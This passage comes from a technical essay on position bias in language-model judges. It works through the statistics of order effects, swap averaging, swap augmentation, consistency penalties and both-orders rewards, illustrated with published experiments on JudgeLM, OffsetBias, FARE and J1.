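| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −3.34 | −4.70 |

The two methods agree closely for the first two judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the flip formula's estimate is very imprecise because it depends on a single first-slot flip. With no such flips, the estimate would be infinite. Liu and colleagues use a more general version of the formula for repeated runs and add a small statistical correction that keeps the estimate finite.

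The formula estimates the size of the slot preference from how often verdicts go against it, so it works only if the judge's verdicts are partly random. If a deterministic judge had an order part of exactly 0.4 on every pair, all its flips would favour the first slot, and the estimated β would be infinite instead of 0.4. For such a judge, the evaluator needs the log-odds themselves.

### Which comparisons identify the constant

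If A always comes first against B, the data give only the sum s(A) − s(B) + β. Raising β by 1 and lowering A's score by 1 changes nothing that the evaluator can observe.

Cai and colleagues give the exact condition under which the order effect can be estimated separately from the item scores. It uses a graph with a point for each item and a line for each comparison. The graph must be connected, and at least one cycle must have a nonzero signed sum. Each step around the cycle adds +1 to this sum if the item being left was in the first slot, and −1 if it was in the second.

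When the log-odds that each item beats the next are added up around the cycle, the score differences cancel because the cycle ends where it began. The total is therefore β times the signed sum. If the signed sum isn't zero, dividing the total by it gives β.

The simplest case is a pair judged in both orders. The route goes from A to B with A first, then back to A with B first, so the signed sum is 2. The log-odds add up to l(A,B) + l(B,A) = 2β, which is the definition of the order part from the first section.

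The condition also allows designs that never repeat a pair. Any triangle of compared models is enough, because three numbers that are each +1 or −1 can't add up to zero. For example, if A came first against B, B came first against C and A came first against C, the signed sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An evaluator with ten candidate models can show each pair in only one order and still estimate β, provided the statistical model holds.

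Evaluators often compare several new models with several baselines and always put the new model first. This layout fails the test because every cycle alternates between new models and baselines, so its steps alternate between +1 and −1 and cancel. A first-slot preference of β then cannot be distinguished from every new model being better by β, however many comparisons they collect. Showing one pair in the reverse order is enough to meet the condition, although an estimate based on one reversed pair would be very noisy.

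Order bias is easier to separate from quality than other biases are, because an evaluator can swap the order of the responses without changing the responses themselves. Liu and colleagues give an example of a harder case, with two model families that each have one candidate and one judge. Each judge picks each candidate half the time. The candidates may be equally good, or one may be better while each judge has a family bias that exactly offsets the difference in quality. An evaluator can't tell which is true from these two judges' comparisons, however many they make.

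### How averaging flattens a judge's preferences

The probability average moves towards 0.5 as the order part grows. Liu and colleagues work out by how much, and their result affects anyone who uses averaged verdicts to decide which judges to trust.

Let x be the score difference between two responses. Averaging the two orders gives the better response a probability of

m(x) = ½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]

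Define D as the judge's net first-slot preference between equally good responses, meaning the probability of picking the first minus the probability of picking the second:

D = σ(β) − σ(−β) = 2σ(β) − 1, so σ(β) = (1 + D) / 2

At x = 0, the two terms of m are σ(β) and σ(−β), which add up to 1, so m(0) = ½. The slope of σ at any point is σ(1 − σ), and it is the same at β and −β. The slope of m at zero is therefore

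m′(0) = γσ(β)(1 − σ(β)) = γ × (1 + D)/2 × (1 − D)/2 = γ(1 − D²)/4

To convert a slope in probability into a slope in log-odds, divide by m(1 − m), which is ¼ at this point. That leaves

slope of the averaged log-odds at equal quality = γ(1 − D²)

Without a slot preference, the slope would be γ. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, which reduces its slope to 36% of γ. An evaluator who estimates sensitivity from the averaged verdicts will conclude that this judge barely responds to quality.

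The factor is exact only at equal quality. In the running example, β = 2 gives D = 0.76 and a factor of 0.42. The content part of the log-odds is 1, and the averaged probability for A was 0.611, which is a log-odds of 0.45. As the quality difference grows, the slope returns to 1 and the averaged log-odds approach a fixed distance of ln cosh β below the true ones, or 1.32 for β = 2.

Because the flattening is uneven, no set of scores exactly fits the averaged probabilities. Take three models with scores 2, 1 and 0 and the same β of 2. The averaged log-odds are 0.45 for the first against the second and 0.45 for the second against the third. In a Bradley-Terry model these would add up to 0.90 for the first against the third, but the averaged value is 1.05. Cai and colleagues prove that this mismatch arises for nearly all scores whenever β isn't zero and the comparisons include a triangle. They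 add that the best fit may still be close, as it would be here.

### Why balanced data and averaged data give the same scores

If the data contain both orders equally, fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the separate verdicts gives exactly the same scores as averaging them first, so it does not avoid the flattening.

Let y₁ be the share of runs in which A wins when it comes first, and y₂ the share when it comes second. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no order term, so it predicts the same probability q for A in both orders. The log losses for the two orders add up to

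−[y₁ ln q + (1 − y₁) ln(1 − q)] − [y₂ ln q + (1 − y₂) ln(1 − q)] = −2[ȳ ln q + (1 − ȳ) ln(1 − q)]

where ȳ is the average of y₁ and y₂. The right-hand side is twice the loss on the averaged data. Doubling a loss doesn't move its minimum, so the best scores are the same. In the running example, both methods push q towards 61.1%.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, prove this for a wider family of models, in which any function F with F(−x) = 1 − F(x) can replace the logistic curve. Their proof requires the data to contain both orders of every compared pair, and their loss gives the two orders equal weight. If one order appears more often than the other, the scores can shift towards the model that came first more often.

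The result also means that fitted scores can't reveal an order effect. Makur and Singh built a test for misfit that treats the two orders separately, and ran it on Chatbot Arena votes. About 10% of random splits of the data exceeded the threshold for misfit with small groups of the most frequently compared models, compared with about 60% for the top 21 models. An order effect would raise these percentages, but so would cycles in the preferences, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

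Balancing the orders still protects against worse errors. Liu and colleagues calculate a case in which γ and β are both 1 and the better response comes first only 40% of the time. Leaving out the order term gives a sensitivity of 0.53. With balanced orders, the factor 1 − D² would give 0.79 for responses of nearly equal quality. Including the order term recovers the true value of 1. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under balanced orders, omitting a small β distorts the scores and sensitivities only in proportion to β². Without balance, the distortion can grow in proportion to β.

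### What happens with real judges

Liu and colleagues tested their model on 65,208 published judgments from four datasets. In the largest, called In-House, 18 judges compared the answers of 45 candidate models to 990 questions. Liu and colleagues estimated scores and position constants on 594 questions, then refitted each judge's sensitivity on 198 others, both without and with the constant. The table shows six judges. The last two columns are calculated from the published values.

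| Judge | D | Sensitivity without β | Sensitivity with β | Ratio | 1 − D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.788 | 0.289 | 0.610 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −0.711 | 0.356 | 0.672 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.475 | 0.353 | 0.415 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.357 | 0.625 | 0.713 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| kimi-k2-thinking-turbo | 0.122 | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| deepseek-chat | −0.058 | 0.646 | 0.642 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

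Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99. The other three judges had zero or undefined ratios. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because 13 of the 15 ratios lie between 0.85 and 1.01, and the result depends largely on the remaining two judges, gemma-3n-E4B and Llama-4-Scout.

The check also can't confirm the model, because both refits use the same verdicts. Near equal quality, the fit without β predicts a probability slope of γ/4, and the fit with β predicts γ(1 − D²)/4. Both have to match the slope in the data, so if the orders are balanced and the score differences are small, the ratio of the first sensitivity to the second must be close to 1 − D², whether or not the judge has a constant order component. The correlation confirms only that the approximation works at the score differences found in practice.

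Averaging matched orders did not remove the flattening, as expected mathematically. The fitted sensitivity was 54% of the order-adjusted value for Llama-4-Scout, 71% for gemma-3n-E4B, and 93% for the median judge, so the problem is serious only for judges with a strong position bias.

Prediction on questions outside the training data is a better test. The table gives the log loss for predicting the judges' verdicts. Always predicting a 50% chance gives a log loss of 0.693.

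| Dataset | Without β | With β | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.623 | 0.482 | 23% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.505 | 17% |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.437 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.529 | 14% |

Adding the length and family terms brought a clear further gain only on Chatbot Arena, where the loss fell by another 0.007. These reductions are large, but they measure how well the model predicts which slot a judge will choose. Knowing that a judge favours the first slot helps with that prediction, so the reductions are weak evidence that the candidate scores are better. To test the scores, Liu and colleagues used them to predict 1,689 human votes on MT-Bench. The order term lowered the log loss from 0.569 to 0.560, a gain of 1.5% with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

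Adding the order term also moved GPT-4 from second to first among the six models in the MT-Bench ranking, ahead of claude-v1. The whole ranking then matched the one fitted to human votes. Only two neighbouring models swapped places, so I would treat this as encouraging rather than strong evidence.

Including β in the model has its clearest practical effect on the choice of judges. An evaluator who drops the three least sensitive judges would drop a different set on three of the four datasets once the model includes β. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B moved from 19th to 15th of 20. Like averaging, the correction can't make a judge useful if it nearly always picks the same slot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of judgments on matched swaps, and its sensitivity was 0.10 without β and zero with it.

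Cai and colleagues tested a case that averaging can't handle, where nearly all verdicts come from one order. They took five order-sensitive judges and kept only 5% of comparisons in the reverse order. A fit that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while the fits with an order term stayed stable on all three benchmarks. Adding eight artificial judges that responded only to position made the pooled fit even worse. It also hurt a version of DIAL without the order term, but not the full version.

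### Is one constant per judge enough?

All these fits assume that a judge's order part is the same on every pair in a dataset. If it varies, subtracting the average, β, leaves an error equal to the pair's own order part minus β. Suppose a judge has β = 2 and a pair has a content part of 0.5 in favour of A. The table shows A's log-odds after subtraction for three possible order parts.

| Order part of this pair | Corrected log-odds for A, A first | Corrected log-odds for A, B first | Log-odds average of both orders |
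|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The correction is exact in the middle row. In the other two, the verdict still depends on the order because the leftover order effect of 1 is larger than the content part of 0.5. The log-odds average is right in every row because it removes the pair's own order part.

Fitting a single constant for the order effect also fails to correct the slope when the effect varies between pairs. Suppose a judge has D = 0.8 on half its pairs and −0.8 on the other half, with no link to quality. The best constant is zero, so the model makes no correction. But the average response curve over the two halves is the same m(x) as before, and the fitted sensitivity near equal quality is still only about 36% of the true one.

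The position bias of real judges seems to vary. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, preferred different slots on two collections of texts. The SummEval counts also suggest this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a β of about −0.2, which Zhang and colleagues call negligible, yet it changed its verdict on 142 pairs, including 38 flips to the first slot and 68 to the second. Subtracting β would leave most of those flips in place, though some may be random. A constant bias describes Claude Haiku 4.5 much better, since 794 of its 795 clear flips went to the second slot.

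*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is consistent with no overall lean, but showed a significant position bias on 24 of the 29. This would be good evidence that opposite biases cancel out if each question's responses appeared equally often in both orders. If they didn't, a one-sided result on a question may only mean that the first response was better.

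An evaluator can check the assumption by running both orders on a few hundred pairs and computing the order part of each. If the values cluster around β, subtraction is safe for the remaining pairs. If they differ by task, a separate constant for each task will remove part of the error. Cai and colleagues leave richer position models to future work. The richest possible model has a separate constant for every pair, but estimating it requires running both orders of every pair, which subtraction was meant to avoid.

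## Does training on both orders remove the effect?

Swap averaging and subtraction both correct the output of a finished model. Swap augmentation instead changes the training data so that a response's position carries no information about the label. If it worked perfectly, one run per pair would be enough, and all the extra computation would happen during training.

A developer can put each training pair in a random order or include both orders as separate examples. Swapping the responses also requires updating anything in the example that refers to their positions. For a model with a classification head, that means inverting the label, and for a yes/no judge it means exchanging "yes" and "no". Tie labels stay the same.

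Swapping the answers takes more care with generative judges because their target text refers to the answers by position. JudgeLM's training examples contain a score for each answer, followed by reasons. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, answer 1 scores 10, answer 2 scores 1, and the explanation calls Assistant 2's response incomplete and Assistant 1's accurate. To make a swapped copy, they exchange the answers, the scores and the answer numbers in the judgment. Automatic replacement can miss phrases such as "the latter response", which would then refer to the wrong answer.

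The swapped copy keeps the verdict that the teacher, GPT-4, gave in the original order, although GPT-4 changed its own verdict on about 14% of pairs after a swap. Keeping the verdict helps because it turns the teacher's slot preference into label noise, which the student can't learn as a slot preference. Suppose the teacher picks A with probability u when A comes first and v when B comes first, and the original order is random. Over many similar pairs, the average label for A after augmentation is (u + v) / 2 in both orders, which is the teacher's swap average.

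### Random order or both copies?

Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Let g₁ be this slope for a pair in one order and g₂ the slope for the same pair swapped. Training on one randomly chosen order uses g₁ or g₂ with equal probability, so the expected slope is (g₁ + g₂) / 2. Training on both orders always uses this average. Both methods therefore adjust the weight in the same direction on average, but choosing the order at random adds a variance of ((g₁ − g₂) / 2)² to the slope for each pair.

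A model with two weights shows where this variance ends up. Let its log-odds for the first slot be θ times the first response's quality minus the second's, plus a slot constant b. Suppose A is better than B by 1, the label favours A, and θ = 1. The slopes are then as follows.

| Slot constant | Order | Probability for the first slot | Slope for θ | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | A first | 0.731 | −0.269 | −0.269 |
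| b = 0 | B first | 0.269 | −0.269 | +0.269 |
| b = 2 | A first | 0.953 | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| b = 2 | B first | 0.731 | −0.731 | +0.731 |

When b is 0, both orders give the same gradient for θ, so the second copy adds nothing to what the model learns about quality. The gradients for b are opposite, so they cancel if both copies are in the same training batch. If each pair instead appears in one randomly chosen order, it pushes b up or down by chance.

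When b is 2, as in the running example, the slopes for b average 0.342, and training lowers b. For any probabilities, that average is

(p(A,B) + p(B,A) − 1) / 2

which is zero exactly when the pair is antisymmetric. If the label favoured B, the two slopes would be p(A,B) and p(B,A) − 1, with the same sum. A swapped pair therefore corrects the slot constant equally well whichever response the label favours, even if the label is wrong.

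Training on both orders of each pair takes twice as much compute as training on one. A developer with plenty of labelled data could instead use that compute to train on twice as many different pairs in random order, which teaches the model more about quality. With that much data, the noise in b is small. The share of n randomly ordered pairs in which the first response wins has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, or about 2/√n in log-odds, which is 0.125 for 255 pairs, 0.034 for 3,500 and 0.004 for 268,000. Duplication is therefore most useful on small datasets. Redrawing the random order on each pass through the data gives much of the same benefit.

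### What the loss guarantees

Tang and colleagues trained their joint preference model with a loss that includes both orders of each pair. For a winner A and a loser B, they maximised the average of ln p(A,B) and ln(1 − p(B,A)).

Suppose a share q of annotators prefers A to B. The expected loss on the pair is then

L = −½ [q ln p(A,B) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p(A,B))] − ½ [q ln(1 − p(B,A)) + (1 − q) ln p(B,A)]

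The first bracket depends only on p(A,B) and is optimal when p(A,B) = q. The second depends only on p(B,A) and is optimal when p(B,A) = 1 − q. These values add up to 1, so a model flexible enough to fit both is antisymmetric on every training pair at the minimum.

Real training stops short of the minimum. Suppose the model's content part is wrong by e and its order part is o where it should be 0. For small errors, the loss exceeds its minimum by about

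q(1 − q)(e² + o²) / 2

An order part of 0.4 therefore adds as much to the loss as an error of 0.4 in the content part, so the loss gives no priority to removing the order effect. A consistency penalty, covered in the next section, adds a separate loss term for disagreement between the two orders.

A model that reaches the minimum can still be biased on new pairs. For example, the model from the section on causes weights the quality of the first response by 1.2 and that of the second by 0.8. Suppose every training pair contains one response of quality 1 and one of quality −1. The log-odds that the first slot wins are 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 with the better response first and −1.2 − 0.8 = −2 with it second. The model is already antisymmetric on these pairs, so swap augmentation does not push the weights towards each other. But if the model then compares two responses of quality 2 and 1.8, the first slot's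 log-odds are 0.96 in one order and 0.56 in the other, so the model favours whichever response comes first.

The yes/no model in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* was trained on both orders of each pair. Its accuracy still differed between the two orders, by 0.1 points on test data similar to its training data and by 3.9 points on out-of-distribution prompts.

### Shuffling in early pairwise rankers

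Developers of joint models took up random ordering early. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) collects answers from 11 language models, ranks them and merges the best. Its ranker, PairRanker, reads the prompt and two answers together. Jiang and colleagues attribute its order dependence to position embeddings, a form of position encoding. They shuffle the two answers within each training pair so that the model learns to give the same preference in either order.

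They still run every pair in both orders when they rank answers. For each answer i, their default method sums l(i,j) − l(j,i) over every other answer j. The subtraction cancels any order effect left after shuffling, so each term is twice the content part. With 11 answers this takes 110 runs, instead of 55 for a single order. Another method keeps a current best answer and compares it with each remaining one in turn, again in both orders, which takes only 20 runs.

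Tang and colleagues also used both orders at inference. They write that the bias "cannot be removed perfectly" and pick the winner by the sign of p(A,B) − p(B,A), which amounts to swap averaging. In both projects, training on shuffled pairs reduced the bias that averaging had to correct but didn't replace averaging.

### The JudgeLM ablation

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of augmentation by training the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM on the same 3,500 examples with and without it. The table also shows results for the same model trained without augmentation on larger datasets. All figures are percentages of the 5,000 validation pairs, except the net lean, which is the first-slot bias minus the second-slot bias in percentage points.

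| Training examples | Swap augmentation | Agreement with GPT-4 | Swap consistency | First-slot bias | Second-slot bias | Net lean to first slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | no | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11 |
| 3,500 | yes | 76.51 | 78.89 | 15.34 | 5.77 | 9.57 |
| 10,000 | no | 78.89 | 78.25 | 17.30 | 4.45 | 12.85 |
| 30,000 | no | 81.43 | 80.89 | 14.54 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| 100,000 | no | 83.71 | 82.62 | 12.31 | 5.07 | 7.24 |

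Augmentation raised consistency by 5.44 points, or about 272 pairs. Most of the change came from a drop of about 225 pairs in flips to the first slot. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by 0.64 points, which may not be a real gain because it is about the standard error of a single accuracy figure on 5,000 pairs.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that augmentation can make the judge attend more to the content of the answers. But training on every pair in both orders reduced the number of flips by only about a fifth, and the remaining flips still favored the first slot nearly three times as often as the second.

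Augmenting 3,500 examples made the judge slightly more consistent than training on 10,000 without augmentation, and left it with about the same net lean as training on 30,000. But the extra examples also made the judge more accurate, while augmentation barely did. A developer who can afford 100,000 labelled pairs can get a more consistent and much more accurate judge without augmentation than with 3,500 augmented examples. Zhu and colleagues put the cost of their 100,000 GPT-4 judgments at about $4,000.

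The benefit of augmentation is harder to isolate at 100,000 examples because Zhu and colleagues' final judges combine swap augmentation with two techniques that teach the judge to work with or without a reference answer. The table compares these judges with plain judges of the same size, all tested without reference answers.

| Parameters | Consistency, plain | Consistency, all three techniques | Agreement, plain | Agreement, all three techniques |
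|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 82.6 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| 13 billion | 83.0 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| 33 billion | 87.9 | 91.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

For the smallest judge, the three techniques together added 1 point of consistency, much less than augmentation alone had added at 3,500 examples. For the largest, they added 3.4 points, putting it well above GPT-4's 85.8%. But the largest judge's net lean rose slightly, from 1.6 to 2.5 points, because flips to the second slot fell more than flips to the first. All three judges agreed somewhat less with GPT-4 than before, probably because they had to learn two input formats. The comparison can't separate the effect of swapping from the effect of the reference techniques.

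### A test with equal training exposure

In a comparison like Zhu and colleagues', some of the gain might come from extra training rather than from seeing both orders. Including both copies of each pair doubles the number of examples, so if the developer keeps the number of passes through the data fixed, the model also gets twice as many updates.

*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for language models that build interactive data dashboards, compares training on both orders with training on one while keeping the amount of training equal. Its judge, DashJudge-8B, learned from 255 pairs labelled by a teacher model. One version made two passes over the pairs in both orders (510 examples), and the other made four passes over the pairs in their original order, so each saw 1,020 examples.

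Swap consistency was 93.9% with swap augmentation and 83.8% without it. The first slot won 51.0% of verdicts with augmentation and 42.9% without. Agreement with human judgments was only 1.0 point lower without augmentation.

All the reported percentages fit a test set of 99 pairs, which would mean the augmented judge was consistent on about 93 pairs and the unaugmented judge on about 83. If the win rates cover both orders and exclude ties, only pairs where a judge picked the same slot in both orders can move them away from 50%. The unaugmented judge must then have picked the second slot both times on 15 pairs and the first slot both times on 1. The augmented judge must have picked the first slot both times on 4 pairs and the second on 2.

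The slopes for b predict this pattern. Augmentation removed a steady preference for one slot and left a few flips in both directions. But the experiment is small, and the 95% interval for the consistency gain runs from 1.0 to 19.2 points, so the true gain could be anything from trivial to twice the measured one.

The augmented judge became consistent with little training data. It reached 91.9% consistency after training on 64 pairs, 89.9% on 128 and 93.9% on 255. These differences amount to a few test pairs, but all three results are above the 83.8% of the judge trained on 255 pairs in one order each.

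### An ablation where consistency hardly moved

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *OffsetBias*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a judge on about 268,000 human preference pairs, plus 8,504 pairs in which the worse response looks attractive but contains a serious error. They trained one version with all the pairwise data swapped and another without the swaps. The table shows swap consistency, which they call positional agreement, and accuracy averaged over both orders.

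| Benchmark | Pairs | Accuracy, with swaps | Accuracy, without | Consistency, with swaps | Consistency, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 81.4 | 76.4 | 91.9 | 88.5 |
| HHH-Alignment | 221 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 93.2 |
| MT-Bench | 2,354 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 88.4 | 88.3 |

Accuracy rose on every benchmark, but consistency rose on LLMBar, fell on HHH-Alignment and stayed the same on MT-Bench. Over all 2,994 pairs, consistency was 89.0% after training with swaps and about 88.7% without, a difference of roughly 10 pairs. Park and colleagues report no significant improvement in positional agreement, but they credit swapping with making the judge more robust in general.

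The relation between accuracy and consistency from the measurement section lets us break down the MT-Bench gain. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from about 72.9% to 74.7%, and the share judged wrongly in both orders fell by almost the same amount. The share whose verdict flipped with the order didn't change. Swapping therefore made the judge better at assessing content on pairs where order had made no difference. If both versions were trained for the same number of passes, the extra updates from swapping could explain this result.

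The hard pairs improved consistency far more than the swaps did. A judge trained on the 268,000 pairs alone, with every pair swapped, averaged 79.5% consistency. Adding the 8,504 hard pairs raised that to 89.0%. Removing only the off-topic hard pairs lowered it to about 86%, and removing only those with deliberate errors lowered it to about 83%.

Park and colleagues designed these pairs to counter preferences for length and style, not for slots. According to the flip rule, the pairs still helped because a judge that notices the error in an attractive response has a larger content part on that pair.

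Augmentation also has limits. After training on more than a quarter of a million pairs in both orders, the judge kept the same verdict on only 79.5% of the test pairs when their order was swapped.

### Why the three results differ

One reason is that the judges differed in how strongly they favored one slot before augmentation. Without augmentation, DashJudge's flips went almost entirely to the second slot, and three quarters of JudgeLM's went to the first. Balanced training data can cancel a consistent preference like this. Park and colleagues' judge already had 88.7% agreement without swaps, and if most of its remaining flips were on close pairs and went both ways, swapping had little slot preference to remove. They report agreement rates but not which slot won the flips, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

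The benefit of swap augmentation also depends on the original order of the training data. If Park and colleagues' unswapped data had always listed the preferred response first, the model would have learned to pick the first slot, and its average accuracy would have been close to 50%. It was 76% or higher on every benchmark, so the data must already have been in mixed order. With 268,000 pairs, any chance imbalance between the two orders is tiny, so swap augmentation can't improve the balance much. A developer whose data always lists the winner first would benefit far more from it.

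JudgeLM's result is harder to explain, because it kept a lean of 9.6 points after training on 3,500 swapped pairs, while DashJudge lost nearly all of its lean after 255. The starting models, tasks and training settings all differ. One possible cause is that JudgeLM learns to write two scores and then a long explanation, so the few tokens that decide the verdict may make up a small part of its training loss. Training would then correct the lean only weakly. Zhu and colleagues could have tested this by training on the scores alone.

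### Consistency and the amount of data

More training data can raise consistency without any special treatment of order. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, on 2.5 million examples, about a third of them pairwise comparisons. Swap consistency over five benchmarks rose steadily during training. It also rose substantially in an earlier run that started from a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

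From start to finish, FARE-8B's average consistency rose from 72.6% to 82.3% and FARE-20B's from 77.8% to 82.9%. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that larger training sets can reduce common judge biases, and present this as a complement to augmentation, not a replacement. They didn't compare models trained with and without swapping, so their curves can't show how much of the gain a balanced order alone would have produced.

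The curves also can't show whether the order part shrank or the content part grew, because the judges became more accurate as they trained. On JudgeBench, where a judge must be right in both orders to score, FARE-8B rose from 48.3% to 55.7%. Comparing the two final judges is more informative. FARE-20B is much more accurate than FARE-8B, with 90.5% against 79.2% on RM-Bench, a test that uses subtle errors and differences in style, but its consistency is less than a point higher. Better judgment of content doesn't seem to have made it much more consistent.

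General-purpose models do about as well without this training. On the same benchmarks, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B averaged 84.1% consistency and GPT-4.1 averaged 85.5%, both slightly above FARE-20B.

FARE's training method could even unbalance data that starts with the better response first in half the pairs. For each pair, the current model writes four judgments, and the developers randomly keep one of those that match the correct answer. If none match, they drop the pair. A model that favours the first slot will be right more often when the better response comes first, so more of those pairs survive. Suppose each judgment is right 95% of the time when the better response comes first and 25% of the time when it comes second. If the four judgments are independent, at least one is right for nearly 100% of the pairs with the better response first and 68% of the pairs with it second. The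 better response would then come first in 59% of the kept pairs, an imbalance of about 0.38 in log-odds that would teach the next version of the model to favour the first slot.

FARE's rising consistency suggests that this didn't happen to any serious degree, and four attempts per example keep the imbalance small for a mildly biased model. A developer who filters judgments this way can avoid the problem by keeping an example only if the model also reaches a correct judgment with the responses swapped, and then training on both orders.

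## Can a model be trained to agree with itself across orders?

Swap augmentation shows a model both orders of a pair, but the loss still scores each order separately. A consistency penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the gap between the two outputs. This works for a model that outputs a probability. For generative judges, developers usually turn to reinforcement learning with a reward that accounts for both orders.

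### Penalising the gap between two probabilities

Xu and colleagues trained their yes/no model this way, on 261,760 pairs labelled by people. They put both orders of every pair in the same batch and minimised

cross-entropy + 0.1 × [P(yes | A against B) − P(no | B against A)]²

Cross-entropy here is the log loss averaged over the two orders. Answering "no" when asked whether B is better than A counts as a preference for A, so the bracketed term is the difference between the probabilities the model gives A in the two orders.

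In the running example, those probabilities are 0.953 and 0.269, so the squared gap is 0.684², or about 0.47, and the penalty adds 0.047 to the loss. If A is the better response, the cross-entropies in the two orders are 0.049 and 1.313, which average 0.68. The table compares this output with three others on the same pair.

| Model's output | A's probability, A first | A's probability, B first | Squared gap | Mean cross-entropy | Total loss |
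|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.468 | 0.681 | 0.728 |
| Same content part, no order part | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Confidently wrong in both orders | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 |

The last three rows all have a penalty of zero. A model trained on the penalty alone could answer 0.5 to everything, or prefer the worse response every time, and still have zero loss. Only the cross-entropy term separates these outputs. Without the penalty, the running example has a slightly lower loss than a constant 0.5, but with a penalty weight of only 0.1, the constant has the lower loss. A heavy penalty could therefore push a model towards indifference on pairs where it hasn't yet learned to drop its slot preference.

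The penalty can also fall while the order part stays the same. If c rises from 1 to 3 and o stays at 2, A's probabilities become 0.993 and 0.731, and the squared gap drops from 0.468 to 0.069. It drops to the same value if c falls to −3, so the model can reduce the penalty by becoming more certain, even of the wrong response. A penalty on the log-odds, (l(A,B) + l(B,A))², would avoid this because it equals 4o² whatever the content part is.

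### How much a weight of 0.1 changes

Swap augmentation already penalises order effects, and the extra term increases the loss from a small order part by at most about 20%. Suppose a share q of annotators prefers A, and let s = q(1 − q). As the previous section showed, a small order part o adds about so²/2 to the cross-entropy. It also opens a gap of about 2so between A's probabilities in the two orders, so the extra term adds about 0.1 × (2so)² = 0.4s²o². This is 0.8s times the cross-entropy increase, or 20% when s is at its maximum of 0.25 and about 7% on a pair where 90% of annotators agree.

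The penalty has even less effect on a severe slot preference. With c = 0 and o = 5, the cross-entropy's slope with respect to the order part is 0.493, while the penalty's is 0.003 because both probabilities lie on the flat ends of the logistic curve. Most of the correction in this model must therefore have come from training on both orders.

Xu and colleagues say they kept the weight small to preserve some difference between the positions, but they don't explain why that difference is worth keeping. One possible reason is that they average the two orders when they use the model, and the second run would add nothing if the two always agreed. This would justify keeping the difference only if removing it made the individual runs worse.

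The penalty didn't close the 3.9-point accuracy gap between the two orders on out-of-distribution prompts. Xu and colleagues report no training run without the penalty, so its effect can't be separated from that of augmentation. The penalty required no extra runs of the model, since augmentation already used both orders. Because the penalty doesn't use the label, a developer could also apply it to unlabelled pairs from the kinds of prompt where the gap remains, though Xu and colleagues didn't try this.

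### Rewarding a judge for being right in both orders

A generative judge's verdict names one response or the other, so the gap between two verdicts is either 0 or 1 and gives no useful gradient for training. Reinforcement learning can be used instead because it requires only a reward for each sampled output. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several judgments of the same input, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each judgment's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes judgments with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

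GRPO requires one reward per output, but a consistency check scores a pair of outputs. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) describes this mismatch for models that answer questions about spatial relations. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) resolves it by giving the judge a reward of 1 only when it picks the better response in both orders, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the judge is right with probability a when the better response comes first and b when it comes second, and that one verdict from each order decides the reward. The expected reward is

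ab = ((a + b) / 2)² − (a − b)² / 4

The first term depends on the average accuracy, and the second subtracts a quarter of the squared order effect, so the reward penalizes inconsistency without a separate weight to choose. In the running example, with A the better response, the expected reward is 0.373 − 0.117 = 0.256. A judge that was right 61.1% of the time in both orders would have the same average accuracy but an expected reward of 0.373. The ordinary reward for a correct verdict would be the same on average for both judges.

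The both-orders reward also gives more weight to improvement in the order where the judge does worse. Raising b by one point increases the expected reward by 0.95 points, while raising a by one point increases it by only 0.27. Unlike the penalty, it gives no reward for agreement on the wrong response. A judge that always picks the first slot also gets no reward, whereas the ordinary reward would give it 0.5 on average.

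The drawback is that the reward is sparse. If the judge is right 30% of the time in each order, a matched pair of verdicts earns a reward 9% of the time. With five such pairs, there is a 62% chance that none earns a reward, and GRPO then learns nothing from them. With five single verdicts and the ordinary reward, that chance is 17%.

### What the J1 experiment found

Whitehouse and colleagues avoided human labels by making one response in each pair worse. For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a language model distorted the request and then answered the distorted version. For 5,000 mathematics problems, they used a response with the wrong final answer as the worse one.

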